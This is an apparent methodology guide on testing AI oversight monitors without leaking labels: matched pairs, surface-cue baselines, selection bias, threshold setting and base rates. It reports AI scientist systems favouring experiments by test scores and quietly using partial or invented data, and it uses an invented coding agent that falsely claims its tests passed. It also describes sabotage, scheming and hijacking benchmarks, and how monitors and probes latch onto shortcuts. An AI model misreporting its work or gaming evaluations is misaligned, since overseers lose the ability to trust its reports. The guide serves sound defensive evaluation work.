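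A simple classifier that saw only the six numbers separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.715. Most of the separation came from negation. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and none of the false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

On HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones, the same six features reached an AUC of 0.973. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same cue because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA. The features were much less predictive on some benchmarks, including PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the AUC was 0.509.

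Namjoo and colleagues also developed a way to prune such a set:

1. Train the classifier on the six features and measure its AUC on pairs it wasn't trained on.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the overall pattern.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier, and repeat until the AUC is at most 0.53.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above 0.53.

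The score in step 2 is a sum over features. Each feature adds the size of its classifier weight times the size of the gap between the two answers in standard deviations, but only if the gap has the same direction as in the whole set. Suppose true answers generally contain more negations and more words, and the classifier's weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.2 for length. If the true answer in one pair has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than the false one but is shorter, the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Length adds nothing because its gap has the opposite direction from the whole set.

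The procedure kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored, and the AUC fell to 0.528. Retraining after each removal matters, because when Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in the resulting order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

Pruning removed 314 verified pairs, and it removed a much larger share from some topics than from others. Only 1 of 10 questions about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions remained, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. At the same overall rate, a set of 20 pairs would shrink to 12. Pruning therefore suits large existing benchmarks, while someone with a few dozen hand-written cases is usually better off rewriting them.

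Rewriting a case can change its label, however. For a separate experiment, Namjoo and colleagues asked a language model to write false answers that contained negations. In an early batch, some of the answers were true because the model had negated the misconception itself. For example, an answer saying that ostriches don't bury their heads in sand is true, so it can't serve as a false answer. A tester who rewrites a case therefore has to check its label again. Pruning avoids this because it keeps the original text and its verified label.

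### Cues that belong to the subject

The true answer to a question about a misconception is often "no", so removing negation as a cue from TruthfulQA also removes part of what it tests. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that the wording of a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much about the answers.

Their separate experiment supports them. It used 131 new pairs in which the false answers contained the negations and hedges typical of TruthfulQA's true ones. They trained nine classifiers, built on representations from existing text models, on the full benchmark and, separately, on the pruned one. Five of the nine did significantly better on the new pairs when trained on the pruned set. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 45% instead of 27%. On 131 pairs with ordinary wording, none of the nine changed significantly. The cue had therefore misled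 some classifiers when it no longer matched the truth, and removing it did no clear harm on ordinary pairs.

A cue belongs in the test set if it also predicts violations in deployment. If coding agents hedge more when their tests have failed, for example, hedging is evidence, and a test set without it would underrate the monitor. The tester needs real sessions to measure how strongly the cue predicts violations, and it should be equally predictive in the test set.

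A cue can also be partly legitimate. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied test sets for guards, monitors that approve or block an agent's action before it runs, in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*. In one set, a tag marks text that an outsider has planted in the agent's material. The tag appears in all 352 unsafe steps but in 321 of the 868 safe ones. A guard should take into account that text comes from an untrusted source, but its decision shouldn't depend on the exact spelling of the tag.

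A second limitation, which is harder to address, is that pruning removes only the cues that somebody thought to measure. An AUC of 0.528 means that these six features barely separate the remaining answers, and the pairs were chosen to make that figure low. Namjoo and colleagues cite a small language model that learned to pick the true answer without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on the unpruned benchmark, compared with 69% for the six features. Some of the difference may come from factual knowledge, since a model can recognise a true statement without its question, but some may come from wording that the features don't capture.

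A cue can also come from how two parts of the input relate. For example, the agent's last message might repeat a phrase from the user's request only in false reports. Neither the request nor the message would predict the label alone, so checking them separately would miss the cue. It is safer to build the cases so that the author has little chance to introduce a cue than to rely on finding cues afterward.

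### Matched pairs

The most direct way to keep the answer out of a handwritten test set is to write every scenario twice, once with the violation and once without, changing only the violation and what follows from it. An author who always writes long explanations then writes them in both classes.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, needed this design for a test of probes, which look for lies in a model's internal activations. They had three language models answer questions in the role of, say, a flat-earther, and again as an ordinary assistant. The role-played answers were false and the assistant's were true, so the instructions at the top of the conversation predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then placed both answers under the flat-earther's instructions. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to separate true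 from false answers, particularly in this matched version.

The repair made the cases less natural. A model told to be a flat-earther wouldn't normally give the true answer, so half of the matched cases contain text that the model produced under different instructions. A probe might respond to that mismatch instead of to whether the answer is true. Testers who move or edit text to match their pairs run the same risk.

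Matching also prevents a monitor from using the scenario to predict the label. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agents that attackers try to hijack with planted instructions, reuses its simulated environments. In four of its five domains, a lookup table that stored the usual label for each environment distinguished attacked runs from the others with 93–98% accuracy, without reading what the agent did. In the fifth domain, email, the same method scored 48%. If every environment appears equally often in both classes, knowing the environment doesn't help predict the label.

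Pairing also halves the number of situations covered, so 40 cases cover only 20 situations. Both outcomes have to be believable in every scenario. The monitor must judge the two versions separately, as it will judge sessions in deployment. If it sees them together, it may only have to decide which of two similar transcripts looks worse.

### Assigning the label after writing the scenario

An author who writes the violating version by editing the clean one can still leave traces of the editing. To prevent this, the author can write the shared part of the scenario before drawing the label at random, so that the shared part can't depend on the label. For the coding agent, the shared part would be everything up to the last test run.

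Tossing a coin for each of 40 cases would give exactly 20 clean and 20 violating ones only about one time in eight, so shuffling 20 labels of each kind is easier. But if half of 40 unrelated scenarios contain some feature, about one shuffle in nine puts at least 13 of those 20 scenarios in the same class, and a rule based on that feature would then reach 65% or more. Matched pairs avoid this because each scenario appears in both classes, so it makes sense to combine pairing with randomization. The author writes the shared part of each pair and then tosses a coin to decide which ending to write first.

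The main limitation is that some violations need preparation. An agent that plans to steal a password may behave differently from the first command, which leaves little shared text to write before the random draw. Xu's exchangeable construction applies this method most fully, since the draw determines the only part that differs, but it requires a violation as simple as returning the wrong value.

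### Writers who do not know the label

Another person or a language model can write the remaining text without being told the label. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this in a test of whether AI agents base their answers on the right evidence. A program works out the correct answers from a log of events in a simulated company. The language model that phrases the questions gets the people, date, event type and a style, but not the answer.

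The program then rejects questions that contain the answer, a document's identifier or wording that suggests what should have happened. If several attempts fail, it uses a fixed neutral template. It also limits how many questions involve the same person or type of event, and balances the number of questions with each answer, so that an agent can't gain by guessing the most common one.

These precautions may not have been enough. As a check, Flynt gave the questions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro without access to any documents:

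| Type of question | Score without documents | Score with documents |
|---|---|---|
| What a person could have known | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Whether one event caused another | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Whether something never happened | 0.487 | 0.359 |

Flynt attributes the scores without documents in the first two rows largely to regularities in the phrasing. The model may also have searched badly, since it did worse with documents on two of the three types. A small gap between the scores with and without documents therefore doesn't prove that the questions give their answers away. There was also no comparison with questions by a writer who knew the answers, so the results show that blindly written questions still need a check, but not how much the blind writing helped.

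For the coding agent, a colleague could write the user's request, the edits and the messages, and a script could add the command to re-run the tests. This takes more coordination. It also doesn't work for text that has to react to the violation, such as an agent's excuse for a failed test, because the colleague would need to know what happened to write it.

### Several authors

Using several authors reduces the influence of any one author's habits, but only if every author writes both clean and violating cases. If one group writes the clean cases and another writes the violating ones, the monitor can score well by recognising who wrote each case.

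Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, found this problem in a standard set of programs used to test how well monitors detect sabotage. People had written the honest programs, and language models had written the ones with a hidden flaw. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.806, beating 20 of 24 language models acting as monitors, whose median was 0.610. The classifier had the advantage of training on half of the set, but it could not follow what any program did.

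Debsarkar and Nahata then replaced one class at a time with programs by Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the word-counting classifier's AUC for the 99 problems where Sonnet 5 had produced a flawed program that met the set's own definition:

| Who wrote the honest programs | Who wrote the flawed programs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| People | Older models | 0.789 |
| People | Sonnet 5 | 0.953 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.905 |
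| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.749 |

The AUC was lowest when one model wrote both classes, but only slightly lower than in the original set. Part of the remaining difference came from the instructions. The AUC fell to 0.693 when the researchers used the same prompt for the honest and flawed programs, except for the request for a flaw. Some of the difference that remains may be legitimate, because hiding a flaw takes extra code.

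The result also depends on which model wrote the programs. In a larger comparison that included failed attempts, the AUC was 0.750 when Sonnet 5 wrote both classes and 0.534 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But almost none of those attempts worked, so Haiku's programs may have been hard to separate partly because they contained no real sabotage.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that variety helps. Probes trained on neutrally worded examples relied on style and failed after trivial changes. Adding four writing styles to the training data improved their performance on styles that weren't in that data. Variety in a test set has a related benefit, because the tester can check whether the monitor does about as well on each author's cases. With 40 cases and four authors, each author contributes only five pairs, so this check will catch only large differences.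 And if all four authors make their violating cases longer, adding a fifth author probably won't help.

### Baselines that cannot see the violation

The tester still needs to check the finished cases. They can do this by scoring a simple rule that uses only surface features, such as length, or only part of the input, such as the user's request. If the rule does much better than guessing, the label can be predicted without the full evidence.

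Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran such a baseline on LinuxArena, a set of sessions by agents working on live software. The average length of the agent's commands separated attacks from honest sessions with an AUC of 0.910, and commands were shorter in the attacks. Debsarkar and Nahata's baseline used only each programming problem's difficulty, number of tests and description length, and it reached an AUC of 0.766 without using any code. Their set included a flawed program only if the flaw worked, and otherwise used the honest program for that problem. Flaws are easier to hide when there are few tests, so the label partly depended on how many tests a problem had.

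A high baseline doesn't show that a particular monitor uses the cue. When Debsarkar and Nahata replaced the human programs with Sonnet 5's, the AUC of a monitor based on Sonnet 5 rose only from 0.944 to 0.966, so the monitor was probably not relying on the author's style. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared only LinuxArena sessions with commands of similar length, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 still separated the two kinds of session well.

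To find out whether a monitor uses a cue, the tester can change the cue and leave the rest of the case alone. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this with 64 steps from the set with the tags, and ran each version three times because the guard's answers varied:

| Change to the input | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| A different name for the tag | 8.3 points fewer steps blocked | No change |
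| Meaningless names for the tools | 11.5 points more steps blocked | 1.0 point more |

They also changed the spacing as a placebo, and the effects on Haiku remained after they subtracted the placebo's effect. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so only its false alarms changed. The same cue can therefore affect one monitor and not another. However, the tag's new name marked the text more clearly as untrusted, and nobody independently checked that the edits preserved the meaning, so some of Haiku's changes may have been reasonable.

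Another approach is to add clean cases that contain the suspected cue. In AgentDrift, 97% of the hardest harmless runs contain a suspicious keyword, compared with 71% of successful attacks, so a monitor that searches for keywords will raise many false alarms. *Position* (2026) describes honest statements written to resemble deception, including sarcasm and recital. Published deception probes often raised false alarms on these statements. Such cases reveal a monitor's weaknesses, but their false-positive rate is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary sessions, so it should be reported separately.

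Baselines are easy to run but imprecise on small sets. With 20 cases in each class, a feature unrelated to the label will have an AUC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of sets. A length cue as strong as HaluEval's would be obvious, but one with an AUC of 0.6 would look no different from chance. The tester should also choose the features before looking at the cases. If the tester trains a classifier on some cases and scores it on others, both halves of a pair should go in the same group.

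### The invented example as matched pairs

In the invented example, the tester now writes 20 scenarios with two versions each. The agent's messages are the same in both, so the hedging phrases no longer predict anything. The only difference allowed is in the command to re-run the tests, which the tester includes as often as real agents do after true and false reports. The same monitor gives these results:

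| Command to re-run the tests | True reports | Flagged | False reports | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears after the last edit | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Absent | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 20 | 12 |

balanced accuracy = ½ × (12/20 + 14/20) = 65%

In 12 of the 20 pairs, both versions treat the command the same way, so the two transcripts are identical. These pairs are realistic even though they look like a mistake, because real transcripts often contain no sign of the failure. Adding a small sign to the false report would bring back the cue. The monitor can score only on the other eight pairs. It flags only the false report in six of them and neither version in two.

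The score is now below the 70% ceiling for the permitted evidence. That doesn't prove the test is free of leaks, especially since the tester has been using the same scenarios to choose among versions of the monitor. The 12.5-point fall from 77.5% is also uncertain because the two scores come from different texts. The reason to prefer the new cases is that a rule based on hedging scored 72.5% on the old ones, and that reason would hold even if the monitor's score hadn't changed.

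### How much a small set can show

A test set of 20 false reports and 20 true ones leaves a wide margin of error, even when the wording doesn't reveal the answer. If the monitor flags 12 of the 20 false reports, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate runs from 36% to 81%. If it also flags 6 of the 20 true reports, the interval for its false-positive rate runs from 12% to 54%.

A perfect result is easy to overrate. Suppose another monitor raises no false alarms in 20 clean cases. If its real false-positive rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)²⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

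r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

So at 95% confidence, the monitor might still flag about one clean session in seven. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough clean cases for 0.99ⁿ to fall to 0.05 or less:

| Clean cases, no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single false alarm raises the last requirement from 299 cases to 473. These limits are one-sided, and a two-sided 95% interval gives a slightly higher limit, 16.8% for 20 cases. Xu uses a two-sided interval for the monitors that scored 100% with the stored value and a rule, and reports that 80 correct verdicts out of 80 in a class establish a rate of at least 95.5%.

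The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent draws from the sessions the monitor will see. Fifteen rewordings of each of 20 scenarios make 300 transcripts, but they give much less information than 300 separate sessions.

The developers don't need to write 299 clean transcripts by hand. They can take real sessions, re-run the tests and keep the sessions where the tests pass. These sessions are suitable for estimating the false-positive rate, but they shouldn't replace the clean half of the matched pairs. The clean cases would then come from a real agent and the violating ones from the tester, so the monitor could again score well by telling the two authors apart.

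## Tuning and splitting without using the test labels

The invented monitor's 65% may still be too high, because the tester used the same 20 matched pairs to choose among versions of the monitor. Part of the chosen version's advantage comes from these particular 40 cases and will disappear on others.

### How much selection adds

Suppose the tester writes ten prompts and none of them works, so every verdict is a coin toss. On 40 balanced cases, the number of correct verdicts averages 20, with a standard deviation of √(40 × ½ × ½), or 3.16. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

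expected best score = (20 + 1.54 × 3.16) / 40 = 62%

In about one test in three, the best of the ten scores 65% or more. A tester who had tried ten prompts therefore couldn't tell from a score of 65% alone that the monitor was doing better than guessing. More prompts make the problem worse, and more cases reduce it:

| Guessing prompts tried | Expected best score, 40 cases | Expected best score, 400 cases |
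|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 54% |
| 100 | 70% | 56% |

In practice, the prompts being compared are rarely independent. A monitor makes many of the same mistakes with ten variations on one prompt, so picking the best of them inflates the score less than picking the best of ten unrelated prompts would. Some prompts may also be better than others, but you can't tell how much of the winner's lead is real from the cases used to choose it.

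Other choices have the same effect:

- The alarm threshold. If a monitor gives random suspicion scores to 20 clean and 20 violating cases, the threshold that works best on those cases gives an expected balanced accuracy of 59%. AUC avoids this problem, but a deployed monitor usually needs a threshold.
- The network layer that a probe reads. A model with 60 layers offers 60 attempts, although neighbouring layers tend to give similar results.
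- The cases to drop. The invented monitor missed 8 false reports and flagged 6 true ones. If the tester discarded two of each as ambiguous, its score would rise from 65% to 72%.
- When to stop. A tester who keeps replacing one guessing prompt with another until the score reaches 65% will succeed within 25 attempts about 64% of the time.

Dropping cases is sometimes justified. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, gave agents a secret malicious task alongside an ordinary one. They discarded about 49% of these runs because the agent hadn't completed the secret task, and their checks couldn't distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt. This rule doesn't depend on the monitors' verdicts, so it doesn't favour any monitor, but the resulting scores apply only to completed sabotage.

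Automated research software also selects on test results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two "AI scientist" systems, which run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Each system has a reward function that picks the most promising experiment. The researchers gave it sets of five experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone:

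| System | Test scores | Picked the best on training and validation data | Picked the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Each row covers 200 selections. If the reward functions had ignored the test scores, reversing them would have made no difference. A tester who lets an agent improve a monitor's prompt should therefore keep the test labels where the agent can't read them.

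This kind of selection is hard to spot afterwards. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify projects that had done it, the model was right 53.5% of the time from the finished paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 70.0% of the time with the logs and code. Testers should record every version they tried and its score, because readers can't work out that history from the final result.

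### Scoring rules that use the labels

Labels can also inflate a score after the monitor has finished, if the scoring rule uses them to improve the monitor's verdicts. The best-known example comes from time-series anomaly detection, where a detector looks for unusual stretches in data such as server loads or spacecraft readings. For years, researchers used a scoring rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any point within a true anomaly, the rule counts every point in that anomaly as flagged.

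*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that the rule is used because one alert during an anomaly may be enough for operators to react in time. But in one of the paper's examples, the rule raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. The detector found only 20% of the anomalous points, and the rule used the labels to count most of the others as detected.

The rule inflates scores especially when anomalies are long. Suppose a series has 1,000 points, including one anomaly of 100 points, and a detector flags 3% of points at random. The detector has a 95% chance of hitting the anomaly at least once. In a typical run it flags 3 anomalous points and 27 normal ones, which gives an F1 of 0.05. After point adjustment it gets credit for all 100 anomalous points, and its F1 rises to 0.88.

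Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that this happens on real benchmarks. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), they found that random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most datasets, ahead of the leading methods, and the lowest F1 without the adjustment.

Monitor tests can contain a similar rule. Suppose a monitor judges each command separately, and the tester counts a violating session as caught if the monitor flags any command in it. In sessions of 50 commands, a monitor that flags 5% of commands at random will catch 92% of violating sessions. If the tester counts false alarms per command, the false-positive rate is 5% and the balanced accuracy is about 94%. If the tester instead counts clean sessions the same way as violating ones, the monitor flags 92% of both, and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

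Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment. One by Kim and colleagues, PA%K, gives credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of its points. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each anomaly as a single event regardless of its length. Other measures need no threshold. VUS-PR, for example, averages the area under the precision-recall curve over a range of tolerances for errors in timing. (Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate.)

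Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested how well the replacements resist random detectors. The table gives the share of 250 series on which a random detector reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors:

| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards flags close to an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
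| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All the replacements work fairly well with a single attempt. Affiliation F1 and VUS-ROC fail when someone reports the best of many attempts, which is the same selection effect as with the ten prompts. The six real detectors are fairly simple, so the percentages would probably be lower against stronger detectors.

Picking the best-scoring of many attempts does little to inflate a random detector's VUS-PR, because anomalies are rare in these series. The detector's precision stays near the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34% here, so even a lucky attempt scores close to zero. In a monitor test with equal numbers of clean and violating cases, random flags would be right half the time, so the test would lack this protection.

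*LEAP* (2026) uses VUS-PR as its main measure, but for comparability it still reports point-adjusted F1 and an ordinary F1 at the "oracle threshold", the threshold that gives the best result on the test labels.

### Setting the threshold on clean cases

A tester can set the alarm threshold without any violating cases. The tester runs the monitor on clean sessions that aren't in the test set, sorts their suspicion scores and chooses a threshold that the desired share exceeds. With 200 clean sessions and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. If the monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, many sessions will tie, and the tester can use the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the target.

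*RATFM* (2025) sets its threshold without labels, at the average of the anomaly scores in the test data plus three standard deviations. The drawback for a monitor is that the threshold would depend on how many violations the batch contains, so a test set that is half violations would produce a different threshold from ordinary traffic.

The clean sessions also have to resemble those the monitor will see in use. Google researchers found large errors when they didn't. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini model and flag users' requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and set every threshold on a separate validation set, also of short prompts. They then tested the probes on other short prompts and on very long ones, with the ordinary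 long prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Probe | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
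| MultiMax with 20 heads (highest scores) | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

The probes that average over the whole prompt miss attacks because a short request for an attack gets diluted in a million tokens of harmless code. The MultiMax probe instead raises false alarms, presumably because the highest score among a million tokens tends to exceed the highest among a few thousand. Its threshold looked safe on short prompts, where it flagged about 1% of harmless requests, but on long prompts it flagged 82%.

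The researchers found this problem because they deliberately made the test data different from the training and validation data. A held-out set of short prompts would not have revealed it. The last row, a design they selected for further experiments, shows that a probe trained only on short prompts can still work on long ones.

They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set. This lowered test error only slightly compared with a typical version. The version that did best on the test set was often much better than the one they kept, so choosing on the test labels would have overstated how well the procedure works.

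Kramár and colleagues relaxed the rule in one place, when they compared combinations of probes and language models by varying the thresholds on the test data. They argue that this is acceptable because they varied only one parameter. That may well be harmless in a large test set, but with 40 cases, choosing one threshold can add 9 points to the score of a monitor that guesses.

### Keeping related cases together

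When a tester tunes on some cases and tests on others, all versions of a scenario belong in the same fold, a group of cases that stays together when the data is split. If one version is in the tuning set and another is in the test set, a prompt that fits the scenario's quirks will do well on both. Excerpts from one session also belong in the same fold, and sessions on the same software project usually do too.

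Beyond that, the choice of what to hold out depends on the claim:

| Held out completely | What the score can support |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | The monitor works on jobs it wasn't tuned on |
| Authors | It doesn't depend on the habits of the people who wrote the tuning cases |
| Monitored models | It works on an agent that nobody used in tuning it |

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a strict split of the last kind. Its system predicts whether an agent will succeed at a benchmark task, and stops the run as soon as the prediction is confident enough, which saves computation. It doesn't look for misbehaviour. To test the system, the researchers held out one agent at a time, trained on the other agents' runs on the same benchmark, and predicted the outcomes of the held-out agent's runs. The data included more than 21,000 runs on three benchmarks, with 16, 37 and 22 agents respectively.

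An agent in this study is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, holding out one agent wasn't enough, because the same model could appear in the training data with a different scaffold and the same scaffold with a different model. The researchers therefore ran two stricter tests. One removed every agent with the same model, and the other removed every agent with the same scaffold. At a confidence threshold of 0.85, the results were:

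| | No agent with the same model | No agent with the same scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of success that were right | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| Runs stopped with a prediction of success | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Predictions of failure that were right | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Runs stopped with a prediction of failure | 26.8% | 11.2% |

The predictions of success were much less reliable for an unfamiliar scaffold than for an unfamiliar model. Predictions of failure stayed reliable, but the system made fewer than half as many. The researchers suggest that the scaffold affects the rhythm of a run, which their system relies on. Holding out the monitored model but keeping its scaffold in the tuning data may therefore make a monitor look better than it is.

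They chose the threshold less strictly. For each benchmark, they used the held-out results to find the lowest threshold that kept the agents' measured success rates within about two percentage points of the true ones, and they recommend that threshold. The claim that the error stays within about two points is therefore partly a result of how they selected the threshold. The bias is probably small, because they compared six thresholds over thousands of runs, and the paper reports the results for every threshold.

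### Tuning on one source and testing on another

Storf and colleagues separated tuning and testing more completely. They wanted monitors that detect scheming from an agent's visible actions, without seeing its reasoning. For tuning, they had language models write two sets of 1,000 transcripts, each by a different method. Half of the 2,000 transcripts showed scheming. For testing, they used 7,500 transcripts of agents that ran real commands in isolated environments. A program checked whether the agent had completed its secret task, so no language model decided the labels.

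The researchers tried 15 prompts on each of three language models, for 45 candidate monitors in all, and chose the best on each synthetic set. The two winners scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the real runs. These scores are partial AUCs, here the average true-positive rate across false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.1.

The researchers tuned the winning prompts further, by hand and with automatic optimisers, but results on the real runs generally stayed the same or got worse. Rewriting by hand did improve the monitor tuned on one of the synthetic sets. They found that the later changes increasingly exploited quirks of the synthetic transcripts, which they could have mistaken for progress if they had reported scores from the tuning data.

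To check whether synthetic tuning data had held the monitors back, the researchers tuned another monitor on 1,000 separate transcripts from the test environments. This monitor scored 0.81, so tuning on more realistic cases brought no gain in this one attempt. The result is encouraging for testers who have few real cases and want to save them all for the test.

The separation was incomplete because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one of the synthetic sets and was also one of the three agents in the test. The results therefore don't fully show how a monitor would perform on an unfamiliar model.

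Before running the monitor on the held-out set, the tester writes down the prompt, the threshold, the measure and the rule for excluding cases. The tester then runs the monitor once. Scoring several monitors is fine if the tester reports all the scores or chose the winner before running them on this set. If a bug forces a second run, the report should include both results and explain what changed.

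### The label-noise test

Testers can check whether labels have influenced a score by secretly flipping some of them. If they flip 20% of the test labels, even a monitor that is right about every case will agree with only 80% of them. A score clearly above 80% suggests that the monitor, or whoever tuned it, had access to the flipped labels.

Luo and colleagues used this design on the two AI scientist systems. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so the systems couldn't have learned it in training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all the data or only in the validation and test sets, without telling the systems. The test set had 10,000 examples.

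Each system completed 20 runs, and 6 of the 40 reported accuracies were above the limit. Agent Laboratory exceeded it once, with 71% against a limit of 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times and reported 100% in three of those runs. When the researchers read the code, they found that neither system had looked at the test labels. In these runs the systems had used only part of the data or made up new data without the flipped labels, and their papers didn't always disclose this. A score above the limit therefore shows that something is wrong, but finding the cause requires reading the code.

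A score below the limit is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If a monitor is right in a share a of cases and the tester flips a share f of the labels at random, its expected score is

a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × f

For three possible versions of the coding-agent monitor, flipping 20% of the labels gives:

| What the monitor uses | Original labels | After flipping 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted evidence only | 60% | 56% |
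| The exit code | 95% | 77% |
| The recorded label, for example in a file name | 95% | 95% |

The label-noise test exposes only the monitor that reads the recorded label. The second monitor reads an exit code, which shows what really happened and doesn't change when the label is flipped, so its score stays below the 80% limit despite a serious leak. The test therefore can't replace the checks for privileged inputs.

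The test also misses moderate tuning on small sets. The best of ten prompts that only guess would score about 62% on 40 cases with flipped labels, far below 80%. The test works best on large sets and on automated tuning, where software could fit the test labels closely.

### What to do with only 40 cases

Splitting 40 cases into 20 for tuning and 20 for testing leaves the test score with a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points. There are three better options.

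Nested cross-validation uses every case for both tuning and testing, but never in the same round. The tester divides the 20 matched pairs into five folds of four pairs. For each fold, the tester chooses the prompt and threshold on the other 16 pairs, then tests them on the four in the fold. If the choice requires training, as it does for a probe, the tester splits the 16 pairs again to make that choice. The five rounds give one verdict on each of the 40 cases.

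If all ten prompts guess at random, the expected score is 50%, as it should be. But the five rounds may choose different prompts, so the score measures the selection procedure and not any single monitor. The method also works only if each round repeats the entire selection process. That isn't possible when someone has written the prompts with all 40 cases in mind, because the cases held out in each round have already influenced the prompts.

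Choosing in advance is simpler. The tester writes one prompt, sets the threshold on separate clean sessions and scores the 40 cases once. The score then needs no correction for selection, but the monitor may perform worse than it would with tuning.

Fresh cases are the safest option when the tester has already tuned on the old ones. They take more work, but the tester can keep the old cases for tuning and doesn't have to work out which choices those cases influenced.

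The tester in the invented example takes this option and fixes the prompt and the threshold. A colleague who hasn't worked on the monitor writes 40 new scenarios with one case each, and a random shuffle decides which 20 end in a false report. The command to re-run the tests appears as often as it does in real sessions. The monitor flags 11 of the 20 false reports and 7 of the 20 true ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (11/20 + 13/20) = 60%

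margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 15 points

The 95% interval for the 60% score runs from roughly 45% to 75%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 70% ceiling for the permitted evidence. A guessing monitor would score 60% or more in about 13% of such tests. The drop from 65% amounts to two cases, which chance could easily explain. The 60% is still the better estimate, because nobody used the new labels to choose anything. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the tester would need about 370 cases. If the tester revises the prompt after reading these errors, the next score will need new cases.

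## Estimating a monitor's performance in use, where labels are missing

The invented monitor now goes into use. In its last test it flagged 55% of false reports and 35% of true ones. Suppose those rates hold in deployment, where 1 report in 100 is false. In 10,000 reports the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| True reports | 3,465 | 6,435 | 9,900 |
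| Total | 3,520 | 6,480 | 10,000 |

Only 55 of the 3,520 alarms are right, or 1.6%. Picking reports at random would do almost as well, at 1%. In the test, 11 of the monitor's 18 alarms were right, but half of the test cases were violations. If p is the share of sessions with a violation,

share of correct alarms = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When p is 1%, half the alarms are right only if the true-positive rate is 99 times the false-positive rate. Even a monitor that catches 95% of violations and flags 5% of clean sessions would be right in only 16% of its alarms.

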